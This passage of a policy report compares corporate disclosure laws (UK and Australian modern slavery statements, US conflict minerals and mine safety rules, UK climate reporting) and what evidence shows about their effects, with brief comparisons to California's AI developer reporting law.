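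A comparison with another British law suggests that companies could have done more. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company can be criminally liable for bribes paid on its behalf, even abroad. LeBaron and Rühmkorf compared the two laws in 2017 and found that the Bribery Act had led companies to significantly change their policies and practices and to impose them on suppliers. Bribery, like forced labour, is hidden and often happens far from head office, so the complexity of supply chains does not fully explain the weak response to section 54.

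The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre concluded that the Act had not significantly improved corporate practices. The Centre was campaigning for a tougher law, which may have influenced its conclusion, but the academic studies are hardly more favourable.

The statements also lacked readers with the power to respond. Modern Slavery PEC found that the government had left monitoring to charities and campaign groups, which didn't have the resources to watch thousands of companies continuously. These groups had to find each statement on a company's website, and the statements were hard to compare because companies left out different topics. Consumers and investors could put little pressure on a company if they couldn't tell whether it was doing better or worse than its competitors.

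Nobody knows whether section 54 has reduced slavery itself. Sara Thornton, then the UK's Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner, cited an estimate of 16 million victims working in the private sector worldwide. British companies' statements contain too little verifiable information to show whether that number would be higher if companies didn't publish them.

### Australia made the topics compulsory

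Australia's Modern Slavery Act 2018 dealt with two of the most criticised features of section 54. First, it made the content compulsory. Companies with annual revenue of A$100 million or more must describe:

- their structure, operations and supply chains;
- the risks of modern slavery in them;
- what they do to assess and address those risks;
- how they judge whether these actions work;
- how they consulted the companies they own or control.

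Companies covered by Australia's Act can't avoid the required topics by stating that they have taken no steps. They must also send their statements to the government, which publishes them on an online register. Like SB 53, the Act does not set a minimum standard for what companies must do about the risks they describe.

Early results in Australia were poor. In *Paper Promises?* (2022), Amy Sinclair and Freya Dinshaw of the Human Rights Law Centre, working with charities and academics, examined 102 statements from the first round of reporting. They chose companies that bought from four industries with well-known abuses: garments from China, rubber gloves from Malaysia, seafood from Thailand, and fruit and vegetables from Australia. They found that 77% of the companies had not addressed every compulsory topic and 52% had failed to identify obvious risks in their supply chains. Only 27% appeared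 to be taking some effective action.

*Broken Promises* (2022), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, examined the second round of statements. About two-thirds of companies still failed to cover every compulsory topic, and 43% still missed obvious risks. The researchers also found that companies had not carried out more than half of the commitments in their first statements.

These reports can't be compared directly with the British studies, because the researchers chose risky industries, graded against their own criteria and wanted a stronger law. The improvement between the two rounds is small and may be due as much to practice as to the law. But the finding about obvious risks is hard to dismiss, because the abuses in these industries had been widely reported. Although the topic was compulsory, fewer than half of the companies in the first round wrote about it properly.

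Studies of environmental reporting also suggest that stricter drafting has a limited effect. Bebbington and colleagues found in 2012 that companies reported better in Britain, where the law was weak, than in Spain, where it was stricter. They attributed this to British companies being readier to accept the reporting guidance as legitimate. In 2018, Chelli and colleagues compared France's stricter law with Canada's rules. French companies took their reporting duty more seriously, but their reports still lacked substance.

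Australia's register has clearer benefits. Researchers and journalists can find statements in one place, whereas the people looking for British statements had to search suppliers' websites. A company's customers can check whether it has filed. But finding the companies that should have filed and didn't requires comparing the register with a list of the companies covered. The register also doesn't give anyone a reason to read the statements.

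The Act required a review after three years. John McMillan, a former Commonwealth Ombudsman, led the review and reported in 2023 that there was no hard evidence that the Act had yet meaningfully changed the lives of people in modern slavery. He recommended lowering the threshold to A$50 million, introducing penalties and requiring companies to have a due diligence system. The due diligence requirement would have changed the nature of the law by making companies look for slavery as well as write about it.

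In December 2024, the Australian government accepted most of the 30 recommendations, at least in principle. That month, Chris Evans became the country's first federal Anti-Slavery Commissioner. Evans can advise the government, support victims and encourage companies to comply, but has no role in investigating individual cases.

### Canada added fines

Canada's Fighting Against Forced Labour and Child Labour in Supply Chains Act of 2023 specifies topics that companies must report on. A member of the company's governing body must sign to confirm that the board has approved the report. A company that doesn't file, or that knowingly makes a false or misleading statement, can be fined up to C$250,000. That amount is small for a multinational but probably large enough to matter to a medium-sized firm.

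The first reports were due in May 2024, so companies have been through only three rounds, and it is too early to judge whether the fines have improved the reports. Canadian politicians have meanwhile turned to import bans. In June 2026, after an American tariff threat, the government proposed tighter rules on goods made with forced labour (Robertson, 2026, *Ottawa moves to tighten rules barring forced labour products from Canada*). Campaigners and members of parliament were still debating the bill in late October.

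### The move to fines and due diligence

British ministers recognised the main defects of section 54 long before they tried to change it. In September 2020 the government promised to make the six topics and the registry compulsory and to extend the duty to large public bodies. In January 2021 it promised fines. The government then took more than five years to bring these changes to Parliament.

A House of Lords committee in October 2024 and the Joint Committee on Human Rights in July 2025 recommended stronger reporting rules, compulsory due diligence and a ban on importing goods made with forced labour. The government agreed with much of this but at first acted only where it didn't need legislation. In 2025 the Home Office rewrote its guidance, *Transparency in supply chains*. In the new version, it encourages companies to follow the spirit of the law as well as the letter, and says it hopes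 for a "race to the top".

On 30 June 2026, the government finally introduced the changes in its Immigration and Asylum Bill. The bill would make companies cover a set list of topics and require the person signing the statement to declare it accurate to the best of their knowledge and belief. It would also let the Secretary of State require companies to submit statements electronically. Large public bodies would have to report for the first time.

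Ministers could fine a company that failed to comply without a reasonable excuse, after warning it. The maximum fine would be £1 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher. For a company at the £36 million threshold, £1 million would be almost 3% of turnover. A company with a turnover of £10 billion could be fined up to £100 million. The government still has to set out the enforcement procedure in regulations, and Linklaters expects the practical effect to depend on how actively the government uses its powers.

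The bill would still let a company do nothing on several topics, as long as it states that the risk doesn't exist or explains why it has taken no action. This "comply or explain" rule is more demanding than the present one, but companies may give boilerplate reasons.

In BIICL's *Strengthening Transparency in Supply Chains in the Immigration and Asylum Bill* (2026), Sofia Gonzalez De Aguinaga expects more organisations to publish statements but doubts that the quality will improve much. Australia's experience supports her doubt about quality, at least for compulsory topics. Fines offer more reason for optimism than compulsory topics do, because neither Britain nor Australia has tried them. But an official can spot a missing statement much more easily than prove that a vague one breaks the law. If the government fines companies mainly for missing statements, companies will have little new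 reason to write better ones.

The bill passed to the House of Lords on 18 November 2026, according to the Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026). The government had already announced that it would go further. In *Responsible Business Conduct*, a statement to Parliament on 4 November, the business secretary reported that a review had found Britain's approach to forced labour too dependent on "voluntary action and reporting measures" (Reynolds, 2026). The government therefore plans to make companies with a turnover above £350 million identify, assess and address abuses in their operations and supply chains. If a company neglected this duty and investigators found forced labour, a regulator could order the company to withdraw goods.

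The new threshold is almost ten times the present one, so most of the companies covered by section 54 would still only have to report. Jonathan Reynolds gave no date beyond "as soon as parliamentary time allows". Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, welcomed the plan in the committee's *Government will legislate on forced labour in supply chains after BIST reports* (2026) and asked for a clear timetable and a properly funded regulator.

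In July 2026, Australia's Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, confirmed plans for a criminal offence of failing to prevent modern slavery, which would apply to companies with revenue above A$100 million. The government also plans civil penalties for companies that don't meet their existing reporting duties. The Business Council of Australia objected that criminal penalties would put paperwork ahead of fixing the problem, according to Kelly (2026), in *“Red tape”: Modern Slavery Act overhaul worries industry*. The government began consulting on the offence in August.

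Foreign pressure seems to have helped bring about these changes. AFP's *Australia to toughen modern slavery penalty after US tariff threat* (2026) linked the Australian plan to US tariff threats, and Byrne's committee noted that the US administration had cited Britain's weak safeguards to justify new tariffs. Reviews and committees had argued for the changes for years, but governments moved quickly only once weak forced labour laws threatened their exports.

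The Australian proposal would give a company a defence if it had taken reasonable steps to prevent slavery. If judges accept a written policy and a training record as sufficient, as American judges often did in discrimination cases, companies will be able to protect themselves with much the same documents they already describe in their statements.

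## What did the US conflict minerals rule reveal, and what did it change?

Companies that report under the British and Australian slavery laws largely decide what evidence to give. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 American law that mostly concerns banks, more narrowly requires manufacturers to try to find out where certain metals in their products came from. Armed groups in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo were making money from mines, and Congress hoped that disclosure would help cut off this income. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, wrote the detailed rule in 2012, and companies filed their first reports in 2014.

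Congress also ordered its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to study the results, which gave the rule more regular scrutiny than most disclosure laws receive. GAO published 18 reports, ending with *Conflict Minerals* (2024), which covers ten years of filings and estimates the rule's effect on violence.

### From a metal part to a filing

The rule covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. Electronics companies use tin in solder and tantalum in capacitors, toolmakers use tungsten, and gold goes into both jewellery and phones. A company that reports to the SEC has to work through up to four steps:

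1. **Product check.** The company asks whether it makes a product, or pays someone else to make one, that needs any of the four metals to function or to be produced. If not, it has nothing to file.
2. **Country-of-origin inquiry.** The company makes a "reasonable" inquiry into whether the metals may have come from Congo or one of nine neighbouring countries. The rule sets no method. If the company finds no reason to suspect those countries, or learns that the metal came from scrap, it says so on a short form and stops.
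3. **Due diligence.** If the metals may have come from the region and may not be scrap, the company must trace their source and the hands they passed through, and try to establish whether they benefited armed groups. It has to follow a recognised framework where one exists, and nearly all companies use the OECD's.
4. **Conflict minerals report.** If the company still has reason to suspect the region, it files a longer report on this work.

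A lamp company, for example, might ask its bulb supplier about the tungsten in the filaments. The supplier would ask the wire maker, and so on up the chain until someone named the smelter that processed the ore.

The rule lets a company keep buying Congolese minerals even after it discovers a link to an armed group, as long as it reports properly.

### What companies reported

The number of companies filing fell every year from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, a drop of 24%, before rising slightly to 1,017 in 2023. SEC officials told GAO that mergers, companies leaving the stock market and changes in business could explain the decline. Another explanation, from people in the industry, was that some companies thought the SEC was unlikely to punish them. GAO gave no figure for how many companies should have filed, so its numbers don't show a compliance rate.

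In 2023, an estimated 97% of the companies that filed reported a country-of-origin inquiry, and 63% reached a preliminary conclusion about where their metals came from, up from 49% in 2015. But 62% of the companies that went on to due diligence still could not determine whether their metals came from the region. Another 33% concluded that the metals may have come from there, and the rest gave no clear answer. No company in GAO's sample ruled the region out after due diligence.

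Two earlier reports, GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2021) on the 2020 filings and GAO's *Conflict Minerals* on the 2022 filings, allow a comparison over time.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that filed | 1,057 | 1,005 | 1,017 |
| Reached a preliminary conclusion about origin | 58% | 51% | 63% |
| Could not determine origin after due diligence | 44% | 53% | 62% |

The percentages come from random samples of 100 filings a year and have a margin of error of up to 10 points, so the change from one year to the next may be chance. The rise from 44% to 62% is less likely to be chance, but it may not mean that companies knew less. The share that gave no clear answer after due diligence fell from 18% to 5% over the same period, so some companies may have begun to admit that they didn't know.

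Companies had good reasons for not knowing where their minerals came from. A company may have around 1,000 suppliers across many tiers. About 95% of companies in the 2023 sample surveyed their suppliers, mostly with the same industry questionnaire. Of those, 42% reported that some suppliers never replied, and 43% of all companies in the sample complained of incomplete or inaccurate answers. Some suppliers described the metals in everything they sold, including products the company had never bought.

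These reports are easier to compare than British slavery statements, because every company answers the same few questions. They are also much less informative than the filing rate suggests. Only 15% of the sampled companies that did due diligence could tell whether their metals had financed armed groups, and all of them reported that the metals had not, even though armed groups were still profiting from the trade. Companies may have stopped buying when they found a link, or they may have avoided looking too closely, and the filings don't show which.

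### Why it was cheaper to say nothing

The rule originally required companies to identify any product they had not found to be "DRC conflict free" (DRC stands for the Democratic Republic of the Congo). In 2014 a federal appeals court struck down this requirement as a violation of free speech. SEC staff then issued guidance that companies did not have to label their products at all, and would need an independent audit only if they chose to call a product "DRC conflict free".

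This gave companies a reason to keep quiet about good news, because the audit requirement applied to those that reported the best news and not to those with the worst. Suppose two companies sell similar phones, and one has traced all its metals to mines with no armed groups nearby. It must pay an auditor if it says so in its filing. If it makes no claim, it avoids that expense, and its filing looks much like that of a competitor that has traced very little.

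In 2023, only seven of the 1,017 companies that filed submitted an audit. Of the rest, 114 wrote that they had not submitted one because of the SEC's guidance. None of the 100 companies in GAO's sample called its products conflict-free.

The auditor gives an opinion on whether the company designed its due diligence in line with the framework and carried it out as described. The audit doesn't establish where the metals came from, so a company could pass with a sound procedure that failed to find the mine.

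In April 2017, SEC staff went further and announced that they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that reported only on their country-of-origin inquiry and left out their due diligence. The statement did not change the law, so the SEC's commissioners can still enforce the whole rule. Staff described the guidance as temporary, but it was still in place in 2024. People in the industry told GAO that companies took it to mean there would be no penalties, and that some were filing incomplete reports or none.

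Most companies that kept filing still reported due diligence, even though SEC staff had said they would not insist on it. In 2023, six years after the staff's statement, an estimated 94% of filers reported it. In 2020 the figure was 78% of those that had made a country-of-origin inquiry. One industry representative said that companies kept reporting because of market pressure and the fear of losing business. Part of the increase may also be due to a change in who filed, since the least willing companies could have stopped. Still, about a thousand companies filed each year, so weak enforcement evidently did not cause a collapse in filing, at least before the 2026 effort to repeal the rule.

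### Who reacted to the reports?

Congress expected consumers and investors to put pressure on companies. Maciá tested this in *Mandatory Disclosure for Ethical Supply Chains* (2023), which classified filings from 2014 to 2016 by how likely a company's metals were to have helped fund the conflict. Companies that disclosed a higher risk had higher revenues and better stock performance than those that disclosed a lower risk. The number of companies reporting a higher risk also grew.

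Customers are unlikely to have been rewarding companies for funding a war. Maciá suggests that readers may take an admission of risk as a sign that a company is honest, or that it puts profit first. The data can't confirm this explanation, and companies that admit risk may differ from others in ways that also affect sales. But the results don't support the idea that the market punished companies with riskier supply chains.

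Maciá found one group of companies that seemed to benefit financially from disclosure. A non-profit had scored a smaller set of companies on their due diligence and plans, and those with good scores had higher revenues in later quarters. The non-profit had turned long filings into a rating that shoppers could understand quickly. It had also scored what companies were doing about the risk, so a company could score well without claiming a clean supply chain.

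Public attention to a company's filing may affect its sourcing even when its sales don't suffer. Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation*, counted how often people downloaded each company's filing from the SEC's database. Companies with more downloads were more likely to shift towards smelters that had passed an audit. Fear of bad publicity could explain this, but well-known companies attract more downloads and may face pressure from campaigners for other reasons.

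### Smelter audits and tagged bags

The strongest case for section 1502 rests on changes in the supply chain rather than on the filings. Thousands of mines produce these ores and thousands of manufacturers use the metals, but relatively few smelters and refiners process them. After smelting, the ore's origin is usually impossible to establish. Auditing what a smelter buys can therefore replace checks that hundreds of manufacturers would struggle to make separately.

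The Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry body, runs the largest audit programme and publishes a list of smelters that meet its standards. In 2023 an estimated 79% of companies that filed used data from such a programme. Baik and colleagues found that the share of certified smelters in companies' supply chains rose gradually between 2014 and 2018, and that more companies bought from a smelter, directly or through suppliers, after it was certified. This is evidence of a change in conduct, which the studies of British slavery statements could not provide.

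The programmes also help explain why so many companies report that they don't know where their metals came from. Smelters keep their sources secret for commercial reasons, so some programmes publish only a risk category or a combined list of countries for all the smelters they audit. A company may therefore know that its smelter passed its audit without knowing which country the metal came from. GAO's figure of 62% probably understates how much companies know about the risk of funding armed groups.

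Workers near the mines put ore from approved sites into bags with identifying tags, which stay with the ore until it reaches the point of export. One organisation that runs such a scheme in Congo, Rwanda and Burundi recorded 1,613 alleged incidents in one year, including bribery and interference by armed groups, and classed 159 of them as highly serious. GAO cites a 2020 study in which households near mines with tagging schemes reported less interference from undisciplined soldiers but did not feel safer. Congolese officials told GAO that they appreciated the attention the rule had brought to the conflict.

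The schemes have serious weaknesses. The campaign group Global Witness reported in 2022 that the most widely used scheme had tagged ore from unapproved mines, some of them occupied by armed groups, as coming from approved ones. In late 2023 United Nations experts reported that due diligence had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu province. Some smelters have left the audit programmes, arguing that many of their direct customers don't have to report to the SEC. Gold is the hardest metal to trace because it is valuable, portable and easy to melt. Smugglers move most of the gold produced by small-scale Congolese miners out through neighbouring countries.

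It is also unclear how much credit section 1502 deserves. The OECD was already preparing its guidance on responsible sourcing when Congress passed the Act. However, American manufacturers had little reason to ask smelters for certificates until the law required them to inquire, and the audits spread once it did. Disclosure probably helped by creating many customers who all needed the same information.

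The EU's conflict minerals regulation, which took full effect in January 2021, applies to companies that import the four metals or their ores rather than to every maker of finished goods. This places the duty nearer to the smelters. Importers must identify and reduce the risks in their supply chains, in line with the OECD's standards, so the regulation is a due diligence law as much as a disclosure law. It also covers conflict zones outside central Africa.

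### Did violence fall in Congo?

GAO found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo. It compared territories that the policy was likely to affect most with other territories in the region, month by month, from July 2004 to December 2022. The first group consisted of territories under a presidential mining ban in 2010 and 2011, plus those with small-scale mines in the conflict zones on a US State Department map. Because this method measures only differences between the two groups' trends, it would show no effect if violence had risen by the same amount in both. GAO also adjusted for mineral prices, rainfall, past violence and fighting nearby.

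Neither the likelihood nor the number of violent events fell in the most affected territories relative to the others. In the average affected territory with small-scale gold mines, the likelihood of at least one violent event in a month rose by 43% to 95% compared with the average before the Act. GAO found no similar spread of violence around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines. A separate analysis of eight neighbouring countries found that the rule probably made no difference there.

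The rule may have pushed armed groups towards gold. Buyers had begun to ask questions about the other three metals, while most Congolese gold went to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia that the rule doesn't cover. The rule may also have hurt legitimate miners. In a 2023 study that GAO cites, Jeffrey Bloem found that the number of workers at the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines in his data fell by 42% to 51%. He suggested that some miners who had lost their income joined armed groups.

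SEC staff objected strongly to GAO's analysis, in a letter that GAO printed with its report. They raised four main problems:

- **Timing.** GAO counted the effects of the rule from July 2010, when the Act became law, but companies did not file anything until 2014.
- **Other events.** Congo's president banned small-scale mining in three provinces in September 2010, electronics companies began a boycott in April 2011, and a rebel group called M23 fought a war in the area in 2012 and 2013.
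- **The comparison group.** Section 1502 covered all of eastern Congo, so GAO had no territory that was truly outside the policy. Violence might have risen even more without the law.
- **The data.** GAO used a database built largely from media and local reports. If reporters paid more attention to mining areas after 2010, recorded violence could have risen without any rise in actual violence.

GAO replied that companies and governments had started responding as soon as the Act passed, so it counted the boycott and the mining ban as part of the Act's effect. Its results also held when it left out the surge in violence after 2017. It argued that violence spilling over into the comparison territories would make its estimate too low. It also cited a study in which villagers remembered more conflict in 2010 and 2011 than the database recorded, the opposite of what the SEC feared. But GAO softened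 its wording to say that the rule was "associated with" the spread of violence, not that it caused it.

The SEC's point about timing is strong. GAO's study estimates the combined effect of a law, a boycott and a mining ban, and it can't isolate the effect of the published reports. This limits section 1502 as evidence about disclosure, because a boycott in 2011 can't have been a reaction to filings in 2014. Showing that the law increased violence is also harder than showing that no large improvement followed. GAO writes in its summary that the rule "has not reduced violence", which is a stronger claim than that it found no evidence of a reduction.

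Baik and colleagues offer the best evidence that the rule reduced conflict. They divided Africa into about 10,000 squares, each 55 kilometres wide, and compared conflict in the years before and after the first filings. In the covered countries, conflict in areas with industrial mines fell by about 35% relative to other areas. GAO set this result aside because it doesn't separate Congo from its neighbours and because the data begin in 2010, after companies had started to respond.

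Both findings can be true, because violence may have grown when buyers abruptly left in 2010 and 2011, then eased in some places as audits and tagging allowed them to return. When Baik and colleagues looked only at small-scale mines in eastern Congo, they found less conflict after 2014 where tin, tantalum and tungsten mines were common, and weak evidence of more conflict where gold mines were common. Both studies therefore suggest that the policy worked worst for gold, the metal companies were least able to trace.

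Even a perfect reporting rule might not have brought peace, because it applied to American manufacturers and the war depended mostly on other people. Besides minerals, armed groups make money from roadblocks, kidnapping, timber and taxes on crops, and M23 earned an average of $27,000 a month from pedestrians carrying goods at a single border crossing. Experts told GAO that they would not expect the rule on its own to reduce violence meaningfully.

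### The mine safety rule in the same Act

The next section of the Dodd-Frank Act, section 1503, had a more encouraging result. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. According to State of the Planet, a Columbia University news site, the mine had received more than 600 safety citations in the previous 18 months. A senator from the state then added section 1503 to the bill.

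Under the final rule, summarised in the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011), companies that report to the SEC and operate mines in the United States must include their safety violations, related legal actions and deaths in their regular financial reports. They must also promptly file a notice when they receive certain serious orders, such as one for an "imminent danger".

The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration already published all of this information online, so Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) could isolate the effect of putting it in front of investors. In *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, they compared mines whose owners report to the SEC with mines whose owners do not, before and after the rule.

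Citations fell by about 11% at the mines covered by the rule, relative to other mines, and injuries fell by 13%. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* reports that the researchers measured citations per hour of inspection, so fewer visits by inspectors would not explain the drop. But productivity also fell by 0.9% relative to the mines outside the rule, as Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports.

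Investors appeared to be the reason. When a company reported an imminent danger order to the SEC, mutual funds cut their holdings by more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the mine safety agency's website. The share price also typically fell by 1.4 percentage points more. Fund managers read SEC filings as part of their job, but few had been checking the agency's website.

Other researchers dispute that part of the explanation. *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* (Olsen et al., 2020) found that the stock market did not react to coal companies' regular safety disclosures, and usually did not react to accidents that killed one person. Olsen et al. did not study the fall in injuries, so their findings don't contradict it. Investors may respond to an urgent notice but ignore a routine table. Managers may also have acted because they expected a reaction, or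 because they disliked seeing the figures in a report with their names on it.

The contrast with conflict minerals suggests that disclosure works better when it concerns a measurable fact that the company controls. A mine owner can reduce its citations by repairing the ventilation or training the crew. A phone maker that wants fewer armed groups at a Congolese mine can question or drop its suppliers, but it has no authority over the mine. Citations are also easier to measure because federal inspectors write them, so a mine owner can't report that it was "unable to determine" how many it received. Anyone can check the company's figure against the government's and compare it with last year's.

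Comparing two rules can't prove this, because they differ in other ways. American mines already had inspectors who could issue orders, so section 1503 added publicity to an existing system of enforcement. Section 1502 had no similar system to build on in eastern Congo. The mine safety result may therefore show what disclosure adds to regulation rather than what it achieves alone. Woody also pointed out that section 1503 leaves out mines whose owners don't report to the SEC, so it can't protect all miners.

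AI developers are closer to the mine owners in one respect, because they control their own models, tests and security. But the frameworks California requires mostly describe how a company approaches risk, and no inspector publishes a count of each developer's failed safeguards or missed tests that readers could compare with the company's own account.

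## Did climate risk reports improve when they became compulsory?

A climate report contains figures, as the mine safety disclosures do, and descriptions of a company's procedures, as the conflict minerals reports do. The main figure is the company's greenhouse gas emissions. The descriptions cover how its board and managers deal with the risks of a warming climate. Many companies published both voluntarily before governments required them.

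### From recommendations to rules

In 2015 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). In 2017 the Task Force published recommendations written for investors, who want to know whether floods, carbon taxes or falling demand for oil could make a company less valuable. The recommendations therefore deal mainly with how climate change could affect a company, and only partly with the company's own effect on the climate.

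In 2020 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates Britain's stock market, turned the recommendations into a "comply or explain" rule. The rule first applied to companies with a premium listing, the stricter of two tiers at the time, for financial years from January 2021. A year later the FCA extended it to standard listings. Britain then added a second duty, under the Companies Act, that does not let companies explain instead of complying. It applies to financial years from April 2022 and covers listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees, as well as private companies of that size with a turnover above £500 million.

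New Zealand passed its law in 2021. About 200 large listed companies, banks, insurers and fund managers had to report for financial years from January 2023, under local standards modelled on the Task Force's recommendations. The first compulsory reports came out in 2024, so New Zealand's record is much shorter than Britain's. In October 2025 the government announced plans to exempt fund managers and smaller listed companies from the requirement.

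The recommendations also became the basis of a global standard. In 2021 the IFRS Foundation, which oversees the accounting rules that most countries use, created the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) to merge several competing reporting schemes. The ISSB published its first two standards in June 2023, one on sustainability in general and one on climate, and the Task Force disbanded that year. The climate standard keeps the Task Force's structure but requires more detail, including industry-specific figures. According to the FCA's consultation paper *Aligning listed issuers’ sustainability disclosures with international standards* (2026), around 40 jurisdictions with roughly 40% of global capital markets were planning to adopt or use the standards.

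### The four parts of a report

The Task Force recommended 11 disclosures in four parts:

- governance: how the board oversees climate risks, and what managers do about them;
- strategy: which risks and opportunities the company has found, how they affect its business and financial planning, and whether its strategy would hold up in different climate futures;
- risk management: how the company identifies climate risks, how it manages them, and how this fits with its handling of other risks;
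- metrics and targets: what the company measures, how much it emits, and what targets it has set.

The last item under strategy is scenario analysis. A company imagines one or more possible futures, including one in which warming stays at or below 2°C, and works out how its business would fare. An airline, for example, might estimate how its profits would change if governments taxed jet fuel heavily.

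Companies divide their emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 covers their own sites and vehicles, and Scope 2 covers the energy they buy. Scope 3 covers the rest, from suppliers' factories to customers' use of the product. A carmaker's Scope 3 figure includes the exhaust from cars it has sold, so it depends heavily on estimates.

### What regulators found when they checked

The FCA and the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) both reviewed the first compulsory reports in July 2022. The FCA's *Review of TCFD-aligned disclosures by premium listed commercial companies* (2022) found that 171 companies together claimed to have made 90% of the recommended disclosures. The FCA then read 31 of these companies' reports closely and compared them with what the same companies had published voluntarily a year earlier.

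| Disclosure | 2020 (voluntary): FCA's check of 31 companies | 2021 (compulsory): FCA's check of the same 31 | 2021: share of all 171 that claimed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board oversight | Fewer than half | About two-thirds | 98% |
| Management's role | 4 companies | About half | 98% |
| Scenario analysis | Fewer than a third gave a result | About two-thirds gave a result | 76% |

The reports clearly improved in the first compulsory year, but it is less clear how much of the improvement came from the rule. The FCA was judging its own policy and had no comparison group of similar companies that were exempt from the rule. Pressure from investors and the United Nations climate summit that Britain hosted in late 2021 may also have led companies to report more. But the number of companies that adequately described management's role rose from four to about 15 in the year the rule took effect.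 The size and timing of that increase make it likely that the rule caused a good part of it.

The companies also claimed much more compliance than the FCA found. Only three of the 171 admitted falling short on management's role, so at least 28 of the 31 in the closer check must have claimed to meet that recommendation. The FCA found that about half of the 31 did, so at least a dozen overstated their compliance. The FCA's test was not strict, since a company passed if its report clearly reflected some of the Task Force's guidance. Many reports named a management committee but did not explain who was accountable or how managers kept themselves informed.

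Companies' claims about scenario analysis matched their reports much better, although it was one of the hardest disclosures to make. Perhaps companies were more candid about it because a missing result is easy to spot, whereas almost any paragraph about a committee can pass for a description of management's role.

The FRC's *CRR Thematic review of TCFD disclosures and climate in the financial statements* (2022) found the same pattern among 25 companies. Of these, 19 claimed to have made all 11 disclosures in full, but the FRC's assessment was consistently lower than the companies' own. Most had done a scenario analysis, but only a quarter put figures on the results. The FRC could not tell from most of the reports how the analysis had informed the company's financial planning. The FRC had chosen mostly larger companies in industries exposed to climate change, which it expected to be better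 prepared than the market in general.

Both regulators also found weaknesses in companies' climate targets. Four in five of the 171 annual reports the FCA examined included a statement about reaching net zero, the point at which a company removes or offsets as much greenhouse gas as it emits. The FCA thought these statements were often unclear and sometimes risked misleading readers. Companies typically had no clear plan for meeting their climate targets.

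The FRC also compared climate promises with companies' accounts. If a company plans to close a gas plant in 2035, for example, it shouldn't value the plant as though it will run until 2050. Some companies with net zero targets did not explain how they had considered climate change when estimating how long their assets would last. Comparing promises with accounts is a useful way to test them, because auditors check the accounts and a shorter life for an asset reduces reported profits.

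Later reviews found slower progress. In 2023 the FRC examined metrics and targets in 20 companies' reports and found only an "incremental improvement" in how they disclosed net zero commitments and interim targets. The steps for meeting those targets were sometimes unclear, and companies' figures were still hard to compare, according to IAS Plus' *FRC publishes thematic review findings on climate-related metrics and targets disclosures* (2023). The FRC also warned that it was now more likely to write to companies that fell short.

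By 2025 the FCA was also reviewing the climate reports of asset managers, insurers and pension providers, which report under separate rules. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings on climate reporting under the TCFD regime* (2025) reports that the FCA thought the rules had made these firms consider climate risks more thoroughly. That would be a modest change in conduct, though it is hard to verify from outside. The firms still lacked data, and ordinary savers found the reports too complex. In September 2026 the FCA scaled back the reports on individual investment products.

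### What comply or explain did

A listed company that leaves out one of the 11 disclosures has to name it, give a reason, and say how and by when it will provide the information. In 2022 the FCA expected companies to use this option mainly for disclosures that needed new data or modelling. It expected them to be able to make the governance and risk management disclosures from the start.

Six of the FRC's 25 companies did not claim full compliance, and all but one of them adequately explained why. Rolls-Royce, for instance, wrote that it had left out its Scope 3 emissions because it was reconsidering whether its earlier estimates were complete and robust. It therefore did not consider itself fully compliant and planned to improve its reporting during 2022. Other explanations were boilerplate, such as a bare reference to "transitional challenges".

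The larger problem was with companies that claimed to comply. Under comply or explain, each company first judges its own compliance. A company that admits a gap has to publish the admission and a timetable for fixing it. One that writes two thin paragraphs and claims to comply avoids both, unless a regulator reads them. Rolls-Royce could therefore look worse than a company with a less careful report, as Hewlett Packard could with its slavery statement.

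Companies could also leave things out without explaining why. The Task Force asked for the strategy and metrics disclosures only where the information was material, meaning important enough to affect an investor's judgement. When one of these disclosures was missing, the FRC often couldn't tell whether the company had judged it unimportant, lacked the data or not looked. It urged companies to explain how they had decided what was material.

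The Companies Act duty requires companies to make the disclosures, without the option to explain why they haven't, but this does not seem to be enough to produce good reports. *FRC thematic review* (Cahalane, Tuson and Akayan, 2025) describes the FRC's study of the first compulsory reports from large private companies and companies on AIM, London's market for smaller firms. The quality varied, and the FRC found something to improve at most of the companies, according to Board Agenda. These companies get less attention from investors than those in the earlier reviews, and many were new to climate reporting, so the result doesn't show that a strict duty works worse than comply or explain. But it resembles what happened in Australia, where many companies failed to cover the compulsory topics in their slavery statements.

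In January 2026 the FCA proposed replacing the Task Force's recommendations with Britain's version of the ISSB standards. Climate reporting would become mandatory instead of comply or explain, except for Scope 3. The FCA argued that reports had steadily improved and that most companies already had the processes they needed.

Companies objected. Liz Cole of the Investor Relations Society, whose members handle companies' relations with shareholders, supported the new standards but raised concerns about competitiveness and whether the market was ready (Cole, *Response to FCA consultation paper on aligning listed issuers’ sustainability disclosures*, 2026). On 30 September the FCA dropped the mandatory part. Its final rules (FCA, 2026) keep comply or explain for all disclosures, including the new ones on sustainability risks other than climate. The rules apply to financial years from January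 2027, and companies will publish the first reports under them in 2028. They can wait a year longer to report Scope 3 emissions and two years longer to make the non-climate disclosures.

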